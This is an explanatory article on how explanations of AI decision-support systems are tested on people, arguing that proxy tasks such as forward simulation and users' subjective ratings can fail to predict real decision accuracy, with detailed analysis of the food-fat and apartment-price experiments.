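# When simplified tests and user ratings of AI explanations fail to predict real decisions

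## How explanations of AI decisions are tested on people

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to users. Much of the field concerns decision support, where an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to follow it. Doctors use such systems to estimate which patients will return to hospital, judges use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and online shops use them to find fraudulent payments. In this setting, an explanation is whatever the system displays next to its recommendation to show the reasons for it.

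The case for explaining AI recommendations is that people and AI systems both make mistakes, often different ones, so a person who can see the reasons for a recommendation should be able to follow it when they are good and override it when they make no sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes this hope and notes that researchers often give better decisions as a major reason for building explanations. The obvious test is to have people decide with and without explanations and count the errors, but researchers have mostly used other, simpler tests.

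### What an explanation looks like

Feature attribution scores how much each feature of the input contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for computing these scores when the model is too complicated to interpret directly. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, professional analysts saw a risk score for each online purchase and the six features that had moved the score most. Features that pushed the score towards fraud were marked in red, and those that pushed it away were marked in green. For text, the usual display highlights the words that contributed most.

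Other explanations use rules or past examples. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin dose. Suppose the system advises a lower dose than usual. The rule-based explanation says that the temperature is below 10 degrees, and that the system would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. The example-based explanation says that it is 8 degrees today, that a lower dose proved correct yesterday at 7 degrees, and that a normal dose proved correct two months ago at 31 degrees. Readers of the examples have to infer where the boundary lies.

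Healthy volunteers, who imagined themselves as patients, tried two styles of explanation for an AI system's advice, one of them based on rules. The rules slightly improved their understanding of how the system worked. Both styles made people more inclined to follow the advice, even when it was wrong, and neither made their decisions more accurate than advice with no explanation. Whether the rules count as effective therefore depends on whether a researcher measures understanding, willingness to follow advice, or accuracy.

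### Three levels of testing

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged explanations largely by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed a classification of tests that the field still uses.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the intended users on the intended task. If the system is meant for diagnosis, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether their diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow experts to do a shortened or partial version of their job, since experts have little time to spare.

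Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing a simplified task. The participants are usually lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest showing them two explanations and asking which is better, or asking them to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. A harder variant is to ask what change to the input would change the output.

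Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants. Researchers choose a property as a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how few features it mentions or how closely it matches what the model computed, then measure that property by computer. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate for types of model that had already passed tests on people. They also accepted it for methods not yet ready for such tests and for cases where testing people would be unethical.

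The field did not widely adopt their order of preference. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a review of 62 articles, of which 97% stressed that explanations serve a user need, but 41% had not tested their explanations on such users. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues still described user studies as comparatively rare, partly because they take time and money. Experts are especially hard to recruit. Amarasinghe and colleagues had three fraud analysts, while Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for tasks that need no training.

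Human-grounded evaluation is an attractive compromise, but its usefulness depends on the assumption that whichever explanation does best on a simplified task will also do best in real use. If that assumption is correct, a researcher can compare ten designs on a few hundred online participants and take only the best to a hospital. Otherwise, the hospital may get the wrong design even though the experiment favoured it.

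Doshi-Velez and Kim did not claim to have shown that results from simplified tasks carry over to real ones. They listed as an open problem which features of a real task a simplified one must keep, and suggested candidates such as the time available and the user's expertise. They also asked researchers to match their claims to the kind of test they had run. Others were less careful, and the assumption went largely unexamined until Buçinca, Lin and colleagues first tested it directly, using pictures of food, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020).

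### Predicting, rating and deciding

A proxy task is a simplified task that stands in for the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim used "proxy" for scores computed without people, but later authors used it for experiments with participants. The most common proxy task is forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from the input, usually with an explanation to help them. A model's simulatability is how well people can do this.

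In a clear example of a simplified test, Baer and colleagues showed 200 people graphs of a quantity over time, with a heatmap over the part on which a simulated AI had based its classification. Participants guessed whether the AI would label each graph Class A or Class B. They had 20 practice rounds, in which they learned the AI's answer after each guess, and then 20 rounds without that feedback. The score was the share of guesses in the second set that matched the AI. The reasoning behind such a score is that nobody could do well without understanding something about how the model decides.

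In an actual decision task, people make the decision themselves and may use or ignore the AI's advice. They are scored against the truth about the case, so they lose points for repeating the AI's mistakes, whereas forward simulation rewards them for predicting those mistakes as well as the correct answers. Someone could predict every alarm a fraud model will raise without knowing which ones are false.

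Whether a study uses a proxy task or an actual decision task is a separate question from whether its participants are lay people or experts. Bansal and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge, with an AI's advice, whether beer reviews were positive or negative. This was an actual decision task because the participants made the judgement and were responsible for its accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues object in general to studies whose participants lack expertise in the work at hand, and would not accept this one as evidence about professional use.

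Many studies collect subjective ratings, either alone or alongside other measures. Participants report how much they trust the system, which explanation they prefer, how helpful or understandable they found an explanation, or how confident they feel. They usually do this by rating a statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Ratings are easy to collect, and they measure how people feel about the system.

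Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, what a person does with the AI's advice. People short of time may follow a system they do not trust, and self-confident experts may override one they do. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that ratings reveal only opinions until someone checks whether they correspond to behaviour. The two do not always match. In an experiment with visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction, but adding an explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy further.

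Researchers worry most about overreliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and other sources contrast it with under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance more strictly, counting only cases in which a person first had the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. People who would have made the same mistake without the AI therefore count as overreliant only under the broader definition.

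The strict definition is arguably the better measure of the AI's influence, but it requires participants to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions do not include this step, and that people may stick to their first answer once they have given it.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is correct. The accuracy of the team, meaning the person who decides with the advice at hand, is then

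team accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

This is a weighted average and holds for any experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues instead write final accuracy as the share of cases in which people follow correct advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. The two formulas are identical when there are only two options, since anyone who rejects the wrong option is left with the right one. They can differ when there are four, because a person can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

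A made-up example shows why the two terms need separate attention. An AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. One group of people sees only the advice, and another also sees an explanation.

| | Correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Correct overall (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 84 |
| Advice and explanation | 76 (95%) | 8 (40%) | 84 |

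The explanation made people agree with the AI considerably more often, whether or not it was right. They gained four correct answers in the first column and lost four in the second, so a researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that the explanation had no effect. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where explanations often raised accuracy when the AI's recommendation was correct, lowered it when the recommendation was incorrect, and left total accuracy about the same.

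The gain and loss cancel exactly here only because the AI is 80% accurate. If the AI is right with probability p, an explanation that adds a points to the team's accuracy when the AI is right and subtracts b points when it is wrong changes overall accuracy by p × a − (1 − p) × b. This is zero when b/a = p/(1 − p), which is 4 for an 80% accurate AI, so a gain of 5 points offsets a loss of 20. With the same percentages as in the table, the explanation would raise the team's accuracy from 87% to 89.5% if the AI were right 90% of the time, but lower it from 78% to 73% if the AI were right 60% of the time. An experiment would show a benefit in the first case and a harm in the second, even though people respond to the explanation in the same way. This is a practical problem in interpreting results because experimenters often control p through the cases they select.

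Schoeffer and colleagues warn against using accuracy as the sole measure, since it can rise merely because people agree more often with a good AI. How often people follow the advice is also an inadequate measure on its own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the AI on exactly the cases it gets wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only on cases it gets right.

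### Better than the person, or better than both

Suppose that people working alone get 60% of cases right, the AI alone gets 80%, and people with the AI's advice get 75%. The advice raises human accuracy by 15 points, which is augmentation, because people do better with the AI than without it. Complementary performance requires people with the AI to beat both people alone and the AI alone. Some papers call this synergy, including *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The example does not meet this standard, because people with the AI's advice are 5 points less accurate than the AI alone.

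The accuracy formula helps show where the loss occurs. People could reach 75% accuracy by being correct 85% of the time when the AI is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. Over 100 cases, they would correct 7 of the AI's 20 errors but reject 12 of its 80 correct answers. To achieve complementary performance, people must correct more errors than they introduce. If they still introduced 12, they would have to correct at least 13 of the AI's 20 errors, which would be difficult for people who get only 60% right unaided.

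People working with an AI sometimes outperform both people alone and the AI alone, and sometimes outperform only people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a group of researchers who used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

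The right standard depends on the alternatives. If law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, augmentation is a sensible goal. Otherwise, as Vaccaro and colleagues observe, one would simply use the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

Neither standard separates the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's advice, though. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier trial for this reason. Five anaesthesiologists tried to predict dangerous drops in patients' oxygen, either unaided or with both an AI's predictions and SHAP explanations. They did better with the AI, but the predictions alone might have helped as much. Testing this requires another group that sees the advice without an explanation. A stricter comparison, called a confidence baseline, also shows that group the AI's confidence in its advice.

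Most experiments do not measure how well the AI performs alone, which is necessary to test for complementary performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons between people with and without generative AI from 420 papers. Only 171 of these comparisons included a figure for the AI working alone.

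## Judging the fat in a plate of food: the 2020 experiments

Buçinca and colleagues scripted their AI's answers instead of using a trained model. They chose in advance which six of the 24 questions it would get wrong, so on its own it was exactly 75% accurate.

Two online experiments in 2020 tested whether people's results on a proxy task, and their ratings of an explanation, would predict how well people decided when shown that explanation. Both experiments used the same pictures of food and nearly the same explanations. In the prediction experiment, which was the proxy task, participants guessed what the AI would answer. In the decision experiment, participants answered for themselves and could use the AI's advice. If guessing the AI's answer is a good stand-in for deciding, both experiments should favour the same explanation.

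### Twenty-four plates and two styles of explanation

Every question asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, such as 30%. Buçinca and colleagues chose nutrition because it is familiar to most people, who might plausibly want an AI system to help with it.

The experiments used two styles of explanation. The inductive style showed four pictures of other plates with known fat content that the AI treated as similar. It is called inductive because the reader has to infer a general pattern from particular cases. The deductive style listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised on the plate. It is called deductive because the reader applies general facts, such as that nuts are fatty, to the plate.

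A careful reader could sometimes tell from the explanation that the AI had made a mistake. In one case, the example images showed that it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the ingredient list included avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

Participants who were given explanations saw one style for 12 plates and the other for the remaining 12, in random order, so they could compare the two at the end.

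For the prediction experiment, Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for pay. They excluded 17 who failed common-sense questions, such as what colour the sky is. The remaining 183 saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, then answered the question "What will the AI decide?" The researchers supplied the true fat content so that people's knowledge of food would not affect the measure of how well they understood the AI.

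The decision experiment kept 102 of 113 recruits from the same website. Nobody told them the true fat content. Eighteen worked without any AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations. The explanations were worded slightly differently from those in the prediction experiment because they now included the AI's answer, which participants in the earlier task had to predict.

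### The ratings changed sides

At the end of each experiment, participants chose between the AI with example images and the AI with ingredient lists. They also rated their trust in each on a five-point scale.

| | Example images (inductive) | Ingredient lists (deductive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction experiment, 183 people** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
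| Mental demand, 1 to 5 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| **Decision experiment, 65 people** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

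People who predicted the AI's answers preferred example images to ingredient lists and trusted the images more, and 61% said the lists took more thinking. People who made the decisions themselves preferred the lists, trusted them more, and called them more helpful by 68% to 32%.

Participants in the prediction experiment were asked which AI they would rather use if they had to evaluate the fat content of food. They were in effect forecasting their preference in the decision task, and most people who actually did that task chose the opposite.

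The gaps in trust are small, 0.15 points in one experiment and 0.24 in the other. The difference in preference between the experiments is harder to attribute to chance. In the decision experiment, 37% of 65 people preferred example images, compared with 62% of 183 people in the other experiment, a difference of 25 points with a standard error of about 7. The 63% majority for ingredient lists in the decision experiment is only just significant (p = .05), but the claim that the two experiments disagree also rests on the 25-point difference.

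### Accuracy barely differed, except when the AI was wrong

In the prediction experiment, people guessed the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either style of explanation. They knew the true fat content and the AI was right on 75% of plates, so they would have scored 75% by ignoring the explanation and always giving the true answer.

Participants scored about 40% on the plates with wrong explanations, so to reach 64% overall they must have scored about 72% on the rest. This means they gave the true answer about 72% of the time when the AI was right and about 60% of the time when its explanation contained a mistake, so the mistakes moved their predictions by only about 12 points. People evidently learned little about the AI from either style of explanation, and a test on which everyone does badly can easily fail to show a difference between two designs.

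In the decision experiment, people working alone were right 46% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's recommendation reached 68%, and those who also saw explanations reached 74%. The two styles of explanation did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. But on the plates that the AI got wrong, people gave the correct answer 63% of the time with example images and 48% with ingredient lists (p = .01).

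Putting these figures into the formula gives the accuracy of each team:

example images: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.743

ingredient lists: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.728

The 15-point gap between the two styles on the AI's errors shrinks to 1.5 points overall, partly because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates and partly because people did slightly better with the ingredient lists when the AI was right. That 3-point advantage for the lists was not statistically significant. If it were real, people and the AI together would be equally accurate with either style if the AI were right 83% of the time, and more accurate with the lists if it were right more often.

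People with explanations scored 74%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI, which got 75% alone. Over 24 plates, the average person shown example images would correct 3.8 of the AI's six errors but reject 4.0 of its 18 right answers. With ingredient lists, the figures would be 2.9 and 3.4. In both cases, people would lose slightly more right answers than they gained. The explained advice achieved augmentation by a wide margin, since people alone scored only 46%, but it did not achieve complementary performance, since people with explanations did not outperform the AI alone.

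The accuracy scores from the prediction experiment would not help a designer choose between the two styles, since they were tied, even on the plates with wrong explanations. The ratings from that experiment favored example images, the style that helped people catch the AI's errors, but the ratings from the decision experiment favored ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues warn against both proxy tasks and subjective ratings. Their data make a stronger case against ratings, because people doing the real task preferred, trusted and felt more helped by ingredient lists, even though they accepted 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations with them, compared with 37% with example images.

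The case against proxy tasks is narrower. The prediction experiment did not reveal the 15-point gap, and its ratings disagreed with those in the decision experiment. Its accuracy scores did agree with overall decision accuracy, since neither showed a difference between the two styles. That agreement is weak evidence either way because the experiments compared only two styles.

### Why the task might change the preference

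Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention. Psychologists have found that people avoid mental effort when they can, even when the stakes are high, as in medical diagnosis. People asked to predict the AI's answer have to study its explanation, while those asked to judge a plate of food can look at the plate, glance at the recommendation and move on.

On this account, people in the prediction experiment had to work through both styles and preferred the example images, which were easier. People in the decision experiment could skip whatever looked tiring. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the second group found the ingredient lists too demanding and accepted the AI's recommendation to save effort, which would explain why they missed more of its errors. They add that the lists may have made the AI seem competent because they required more thought.

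In the prediction experiment, people rated the lists as more demanding than the example images, but only by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The decision experiment had no question about mental demand, so we can only infer how much effort its participants made. Those who saw lists followed 81% of the AI's right recommendations and 52% of its wrong ones. If they had skipped the lists altogether and copied the AI, the two rates would have been equal. Those who saw example images followed 78% of the right recommendations and 37% of the wrong ones, so people got something out of the lists, but less than they got out of the images.

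Another possibility, which doesn't require a difference in effort, is that the AI's mistakes were easier to see in pictures. A person who sees churros next to four plates of fries can tell that something is off without knowing anything about fat. This would explain the gap on the AI's errors and might also explain the ratings, since people who catch an AI making mistakes have reason to trust it less. In the decision experiment, people caught more mistakes with example images. In the prediction experiment, they noticed wrong examples and wrong ingredients about equally often, and the images were not rated lower. Buçinca and colleagues did not record how long people looked at each explanation or make the mistakes equally visible in both styles, either of which could help separate the two possibilities.

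If attention is what matters, the remedy would be to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues later tested designs that do this.

### Eleven people thinking aloud

To find out what people were doing with the explanations, Buçinca and colleagues invited 11 people aged 23 to 29 to a laboratory. Most were graduate students, from fields such as design, biomedical engineering and education. They thought aloud while doing the decision task with both styles of explanation, then had a short interview.

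Eight of the 11 participants preferred example images, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These answers followed the pattern from the prediction experiment, although the researchers had expected them to resemble those in the decision experiment because the task was the same.

The participants' comments suggest why. People who liked the example images treated the four pictures as evidence, and one said they "knew that it had data backing it up". People who liked the lists were impressed that the AI could recognise the food. One participant reasoned that if it knew the item was steak, it probably knew more than they did about the fat in steak. Several people said that the lists made them think harder and take longer. One participant often used the example images only to confirm a judgement they had already made, whereas people with the lists tended to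 weigh the ingredients and the recommendation before deciding.

Mistakes did not always reduce participants' trust in the AI. They were fairly forgiving when an error seemed reasonable for an AI to make, but lost more trust when an error clashed with its earlier performance. One participant had seen the AI recognise several desserts and could not understand why it failed on another.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that thinking aloud changed the behaviour they wanted to observe. People have to pay attention to an explanation to talk about it, so the method may have made the decision task more like the prediction task. This matters beyond their study because researchers often use the think-aloud method to test interfaces.

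The finding fits the attention account, but it is weak evidence. If people had no preference, a split at least as lopsided as eight to three would turn up about 23% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as ten to one about 1% of the time. The participants were also younger and more uniformly educated than a sample from Mechanical Turk is likely to be, and they sat in a laboratory with a researcher. Any of these differences could have affected their preferences. To know how much the talking contributed, Buçinca and colleagues would have needed a group from the same population that worked silently.

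Many participants said that errors were easier to spot with the example images, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when they saw those images. In the online decision experiment, participants agreed with wrong recommendations less often when they saw example images. This difference is hard to explain if thinking aloud makes people examine explanations closely, because close examination should have helped them reject bad advice, particularly with the explanations that they said made errors obvious. Some had not noticed that the main picture differed from the four examples, and others thought it was similar enough.

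### How far the numbers can carry the conclusion

The two online experiments differed in more than the task. The prediction experiment paid $2 for about seven minutes (about $17 an hour), and the decision experiment paid $5 for about ten minutes ($30 an hour). Each had different participants, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to a task. Participants rated their trust once per explanation style in the prediction experiment and every four questions in the decision experiment. The two groups also saw slightly different explanations, and only one group knew the true fat content. Higher pay alone is unlikely to have made people like ingredient lists, but the design can't rule out that some combination of these differences contributed to the reversal.

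People working alone were right 46% of the time on a yes-or-no question, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 18 people and 24 plates each, that difference is well within what chance would produce, so these participants knew almost nothing useful for the task. The rise to 72% for everyone who saw the AI's advice is therefore less remarkable than it sounds, because a person who is guessing gains from almost any advice that is better than chance. The low score also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about professionals such as fraud analysts and doctors, who know a great deal about their cases. People who are guessing have little knowledge to add to the AI's, and their best strategy is to copy it every time.

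The study also doesn't settle whether explanations helped at all. Buçinca and colleagues report the rise from 68% with advice alone to 74% with explanations as significant (p = .02), but their statistical test treated every answer as a separate piece of evidence, even though each person gave 24 answers. The degrees of freedom show this, because they are roughly the number of independent observations minus the number of averages being compared. The paper gives 2,014. The 19 people with advice alone and the 65 with explanations gave 2,016 answers in total, and subtracting two for the two group averages leaves 2,014.

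Twenty-four answers from one person are not independent. Someone who knows a lot about food, or who always copies the AI, will do consistently better than someone who clicks at random. The usual correction divides the test statistic, F, by

1 + (24 − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. The F for this comparison was 5.10, and with 84 people it needs to be about 3.96 or more to count as significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of only 0.013 is enough to bring it below that line. That corresponds to people differing in their true accuracy by a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and real people very likely differ by more than that. The 6-point gain may be genuine, but 19 people in the comparison group are too few to establish it.

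The effect of the AI's advice would remain significant after the same correction. Even if each person's 24 answers counted as a single answer, its F would fall from 118 to about 4.9, still above the threshold for significance. Buçinca and colleagues also compared the two styles person by person, so the 15-point gap on the AI's errors does not have this flaw. However, that gap rests on few errors per person. If the decision experiment followed the same schedule as the prediction experiment, each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each style, and rejected on average 1.9 of them with example images and 1.4 with ingredient lists.

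Both kinds of explanation also raised people's ratings of trust, helpfulness and understanding compared with advice alone. Those tests probably overstate the evidence too, because they likewise counted individual ratings, and one person's ratings tend to be very similar.

People did better with example images than with ingredient lists when the AI was wrong, but this also doesn't tell us whether either kind of explanation reduced or increased overreliance compared with no explanation. Buçinca and colleagues report only overall accuracy for the 19 people who got advice alone, not how often they rejected the AI's wrong recommendations.

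Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with an almost identical set-up. They report in one sentence, without figures, that the main results were again significant. The repeat makes it much less likely that the reversal was a fluke of one sample. It does not rule out differences in pay or procedure between the two tasks as the cause if, as seems likely, those were also the same the second time.

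### What later comparisons of the two styles found

The food study soon became a standard citation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites it as evidence that common proxy tasks may not predict performance in actual decisions. The survey sensibly calls for new proxy tasks with a verified connection to real tasks. However, it emphasizes performance, while the food study's clearest reversal was in trust and preference.

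The nearest thing to an independent check of the food study is the diabetes study by van der Waa and colleagues, submitted in February 2020, a month before the food study appeared at a conference. The design was similar, though it was not a replication. Both studies used fictitious systems, and the diabetes study's rules and examples resemble the food study's ingredient lists and example images. In one diabetes experiment, 45 people were asked to predict the system's advice. In another, 45 different people were asked to decide on the insulin dose themselves.

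In van der Waa and colleagues' prediction experiment, people saw 18 situations with advice and then predicted the advice in 30 new ones. Neither rules nor examples improved their predictions. Rules did make people much better at naming the factor that had decided the advice, and made them feel they understood the system better. But how well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they predicted its advice (the correlation was −0.007).

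In the decision experiment, the system used slightly wrong thresholds. For instance, it advised a higher dose above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. Its advice was right two-thirds of the time, and participants got feedback on 18 practice decisions to help them learn when to distrust it. Neither style made their decisions significantly more accurate. People's confidence that they could tell good advice from bad was again nearly unrelated to how often they decided correctly (a correlation of 0.15).

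This supports the warning about ratings, but the evidence on proxy tasks is mixed. The study found no difference between the explanation styles, either when people predicted the advice or when they made decisions. Rules clearly helped people name the decisive factor, but the study found no such benefit in their decisions. With 15 people in each group, however, it could have missed a fairly large improvement. Van der Waa and colleagues did not ask which style people preferred, so they could not have found the reversal that Buçinca and colleagues found.

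Later studies have mostly examined the decision task alone, and their results differ on which style of explanation protects people from the AI's errors. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants predicted people's incomes and classified short biographies. Explanations by example produced complementary performance, while explanations that highlighted input features did not. The examples helped people follow the AI when it was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. These results match the food study's, although the improvement over people working alone was only marginally significant for incomes (p = .07) and modest for biographies (p = .04).

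Two larger or more realistic tests suggest the opposite. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) asked 659 people to recognise handwritten digits and 665 to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with AI advice from trained neural networks instead of a script. In both tests, examples were the most persuasive style, even when the AI was wrong. The clearest harm was on digits where the network was wrong but confident, where examples cut the odds of a correct answer to about an eighth of the odds with no explanation. When the network was confident about a digit, people agreed with it more often if they saw examples than if they saw a deductive explanation. In the food study, people had agreed with the AI more often when they saw the deductive style.

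The same team then studied a task that is hard for both people and machines. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) had 184 people with little trading experience decide whether to buy or sell four stocks. The AI was a standard trained model, and participants could see its confidence. When its confidence was high, people decided better with deductive explanations than with examples. They also did better with what the researchers call abductive explanations, which present the AI's conclusion with some of the evidence and leave the reader to find the most likely reason for it.

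Cau and colleagues suggest that examples can mislead because the system picks ones that resemble the case at hand and belong to the class it has predicted. If it misclassifies a badly written 4 as a 9, it will show 9s that look like that 4, and the mistake will seem reasonable. The churros worked differently because the plates the AI rated as similar did not look similar enough to a person. Whether examples expose an error or disguise it may therefore depend on how closely the AI's measure of similarity matches the user's judgment. In the food study, the researchers controlled both the errors and the examples.

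None of these four studies repeated both experiments with the same styles, tasks and ratings. The evidence for the reversal in preference therefore still comes only from Buçinca and colleagues' two experiments and their own repeat. Other researchers have tested the gap on the AI's errors more, and its direction has varied by task.

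## Predicting a model's output versus using it well

Buçinca and colleagues gave the prediction task and the decision task to different people. Having the same people do both tasks on the same cases gives a tighter comparison. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this with apartment prices in the first two of the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which had 3,800 participants in all. People who could see how a simple model worked were much better at predicting its output, but they did not make better use of it and were often worse at correcting its large mistakes.

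Researchers who rely on simplified measures assume that an explanation with a high computed score or high ratings will help people predict the model, and that people who can predict a model will use it well. Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. The apartment experiments tested whether predicting a model better leads to better decisions. Baer and colleagues asked participants to guess how an AI would label graphs, to test whether explanations with higher computed scores help people predict the model better. They also collected ratings. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared computed scores, ratings and tasks close to forward simulation for the same three explanation methods.

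### Two guesses about every apartment

The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, and the apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants saw eight features of each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance to the subway. A linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, predicted the sale price.

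Some people saw a version of the model that used two features, and others saw one that used all eight. Half of each group saw the weights (a clear model), and half saw only the predicted price (a black box). Both versions gave the same rounded predictions on the ordinary test apartments, so any difference in behaviour there had to come from the display. A fifth group priced the apartments without a model.

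The clear two-feature model is simple enough to work out by hand:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000, which the screen rounded to $1.0 million. The apartment sold for $925,000.

After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves (an actual decision task).

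The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model prices such apartments badly because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million, but the apartment sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model priced it at about $1.5 million.

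The second experiment repeated the first with prices at a tenth of the New York level, closer to those in the rest of the country. In the third, people priced all twelve apartments themselves before learning there was a model. In the fourth, participants no longer guessed the model's output, and half received a warning about unusual apartments. The table gives the results in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics and group sizes as t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

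| | Predicting the model's output: clear two-feature model against the other three | Following the model on ordinary apartments: clear two-feature model against black-box eight-feature model | Correcting the model on the three-bathroom apartment: clear models against black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, New York prices (1,250 people) | 0.88 better | 0.06, not significant | 0.19 worse |
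| Experiment 2, lower prices (750) | 0.98 better | 0.06, not significant | 0.34 worse |
| Experiment 3, own estimate first (1,000) | – | 0.09, not significant | 0.01, not significant |
| Experiment 4, no warning (397) | – | – | 0.37 worse |
| Experiment 4, warning (403) | – | – | 0.00, not significant |

An advantage of 0.88 standard deviations means that the average person with the clear two-feature model predicted its output better than roughly four in five people in the other groups. Yet people with that model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did.

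People would have priced the ordinary apartments more accurately if they had followed the model more closely. Those with a model did better on these apartments than those without one but worse than the model alone, so they achieved augmentation but not complementary performance. The researchers also sized the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people strayed from the model's predictions. That is half the increment to which the screen rounded prices, so they are unlikely to have missed a big benefit.

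The planned comparison changes two things at once, because the clear two-feature model differs from the eight-feature black box in both transparency and size. In the first experiment, these differences had opposite effects that largely cancelled out. People followed clear models slightly less closely than black boxes (0.15 standard deviations, p = .016), and perhaps followed two-feature models slightly more closely than eight-feature ones (0.09, p = .14). Showing the weights by itself made people a little less likely to follow advice that would have helped them.

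Seeing the weights did not always help people predict the model's output either. Participants who saw all eight weights did worst of all the groups given a model, both at predicting its output and at pricing ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the result appeared in both of their first two experiments. People predicted the output best when the model was small and its weights were visible.

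In three samples, people with a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people with a black box did. The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is weaker because the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's, although people with clear models gave estimates further from the true sale price. In the first experiment, all the groups with a model overpriced both apartments compared with the group without one.

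### Why knowing the formula did not help

A participant with the clear two-feature model could calculate the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment as 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. Anyone who did this would get a nearly perfect simulation score while reproducing the model's mistake. Recognizing the mistake requires knowing something about apartments, such as that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom home. Forward simulation tests whether people know the model, but overriding it well also requires information about the case that is missing from the model.

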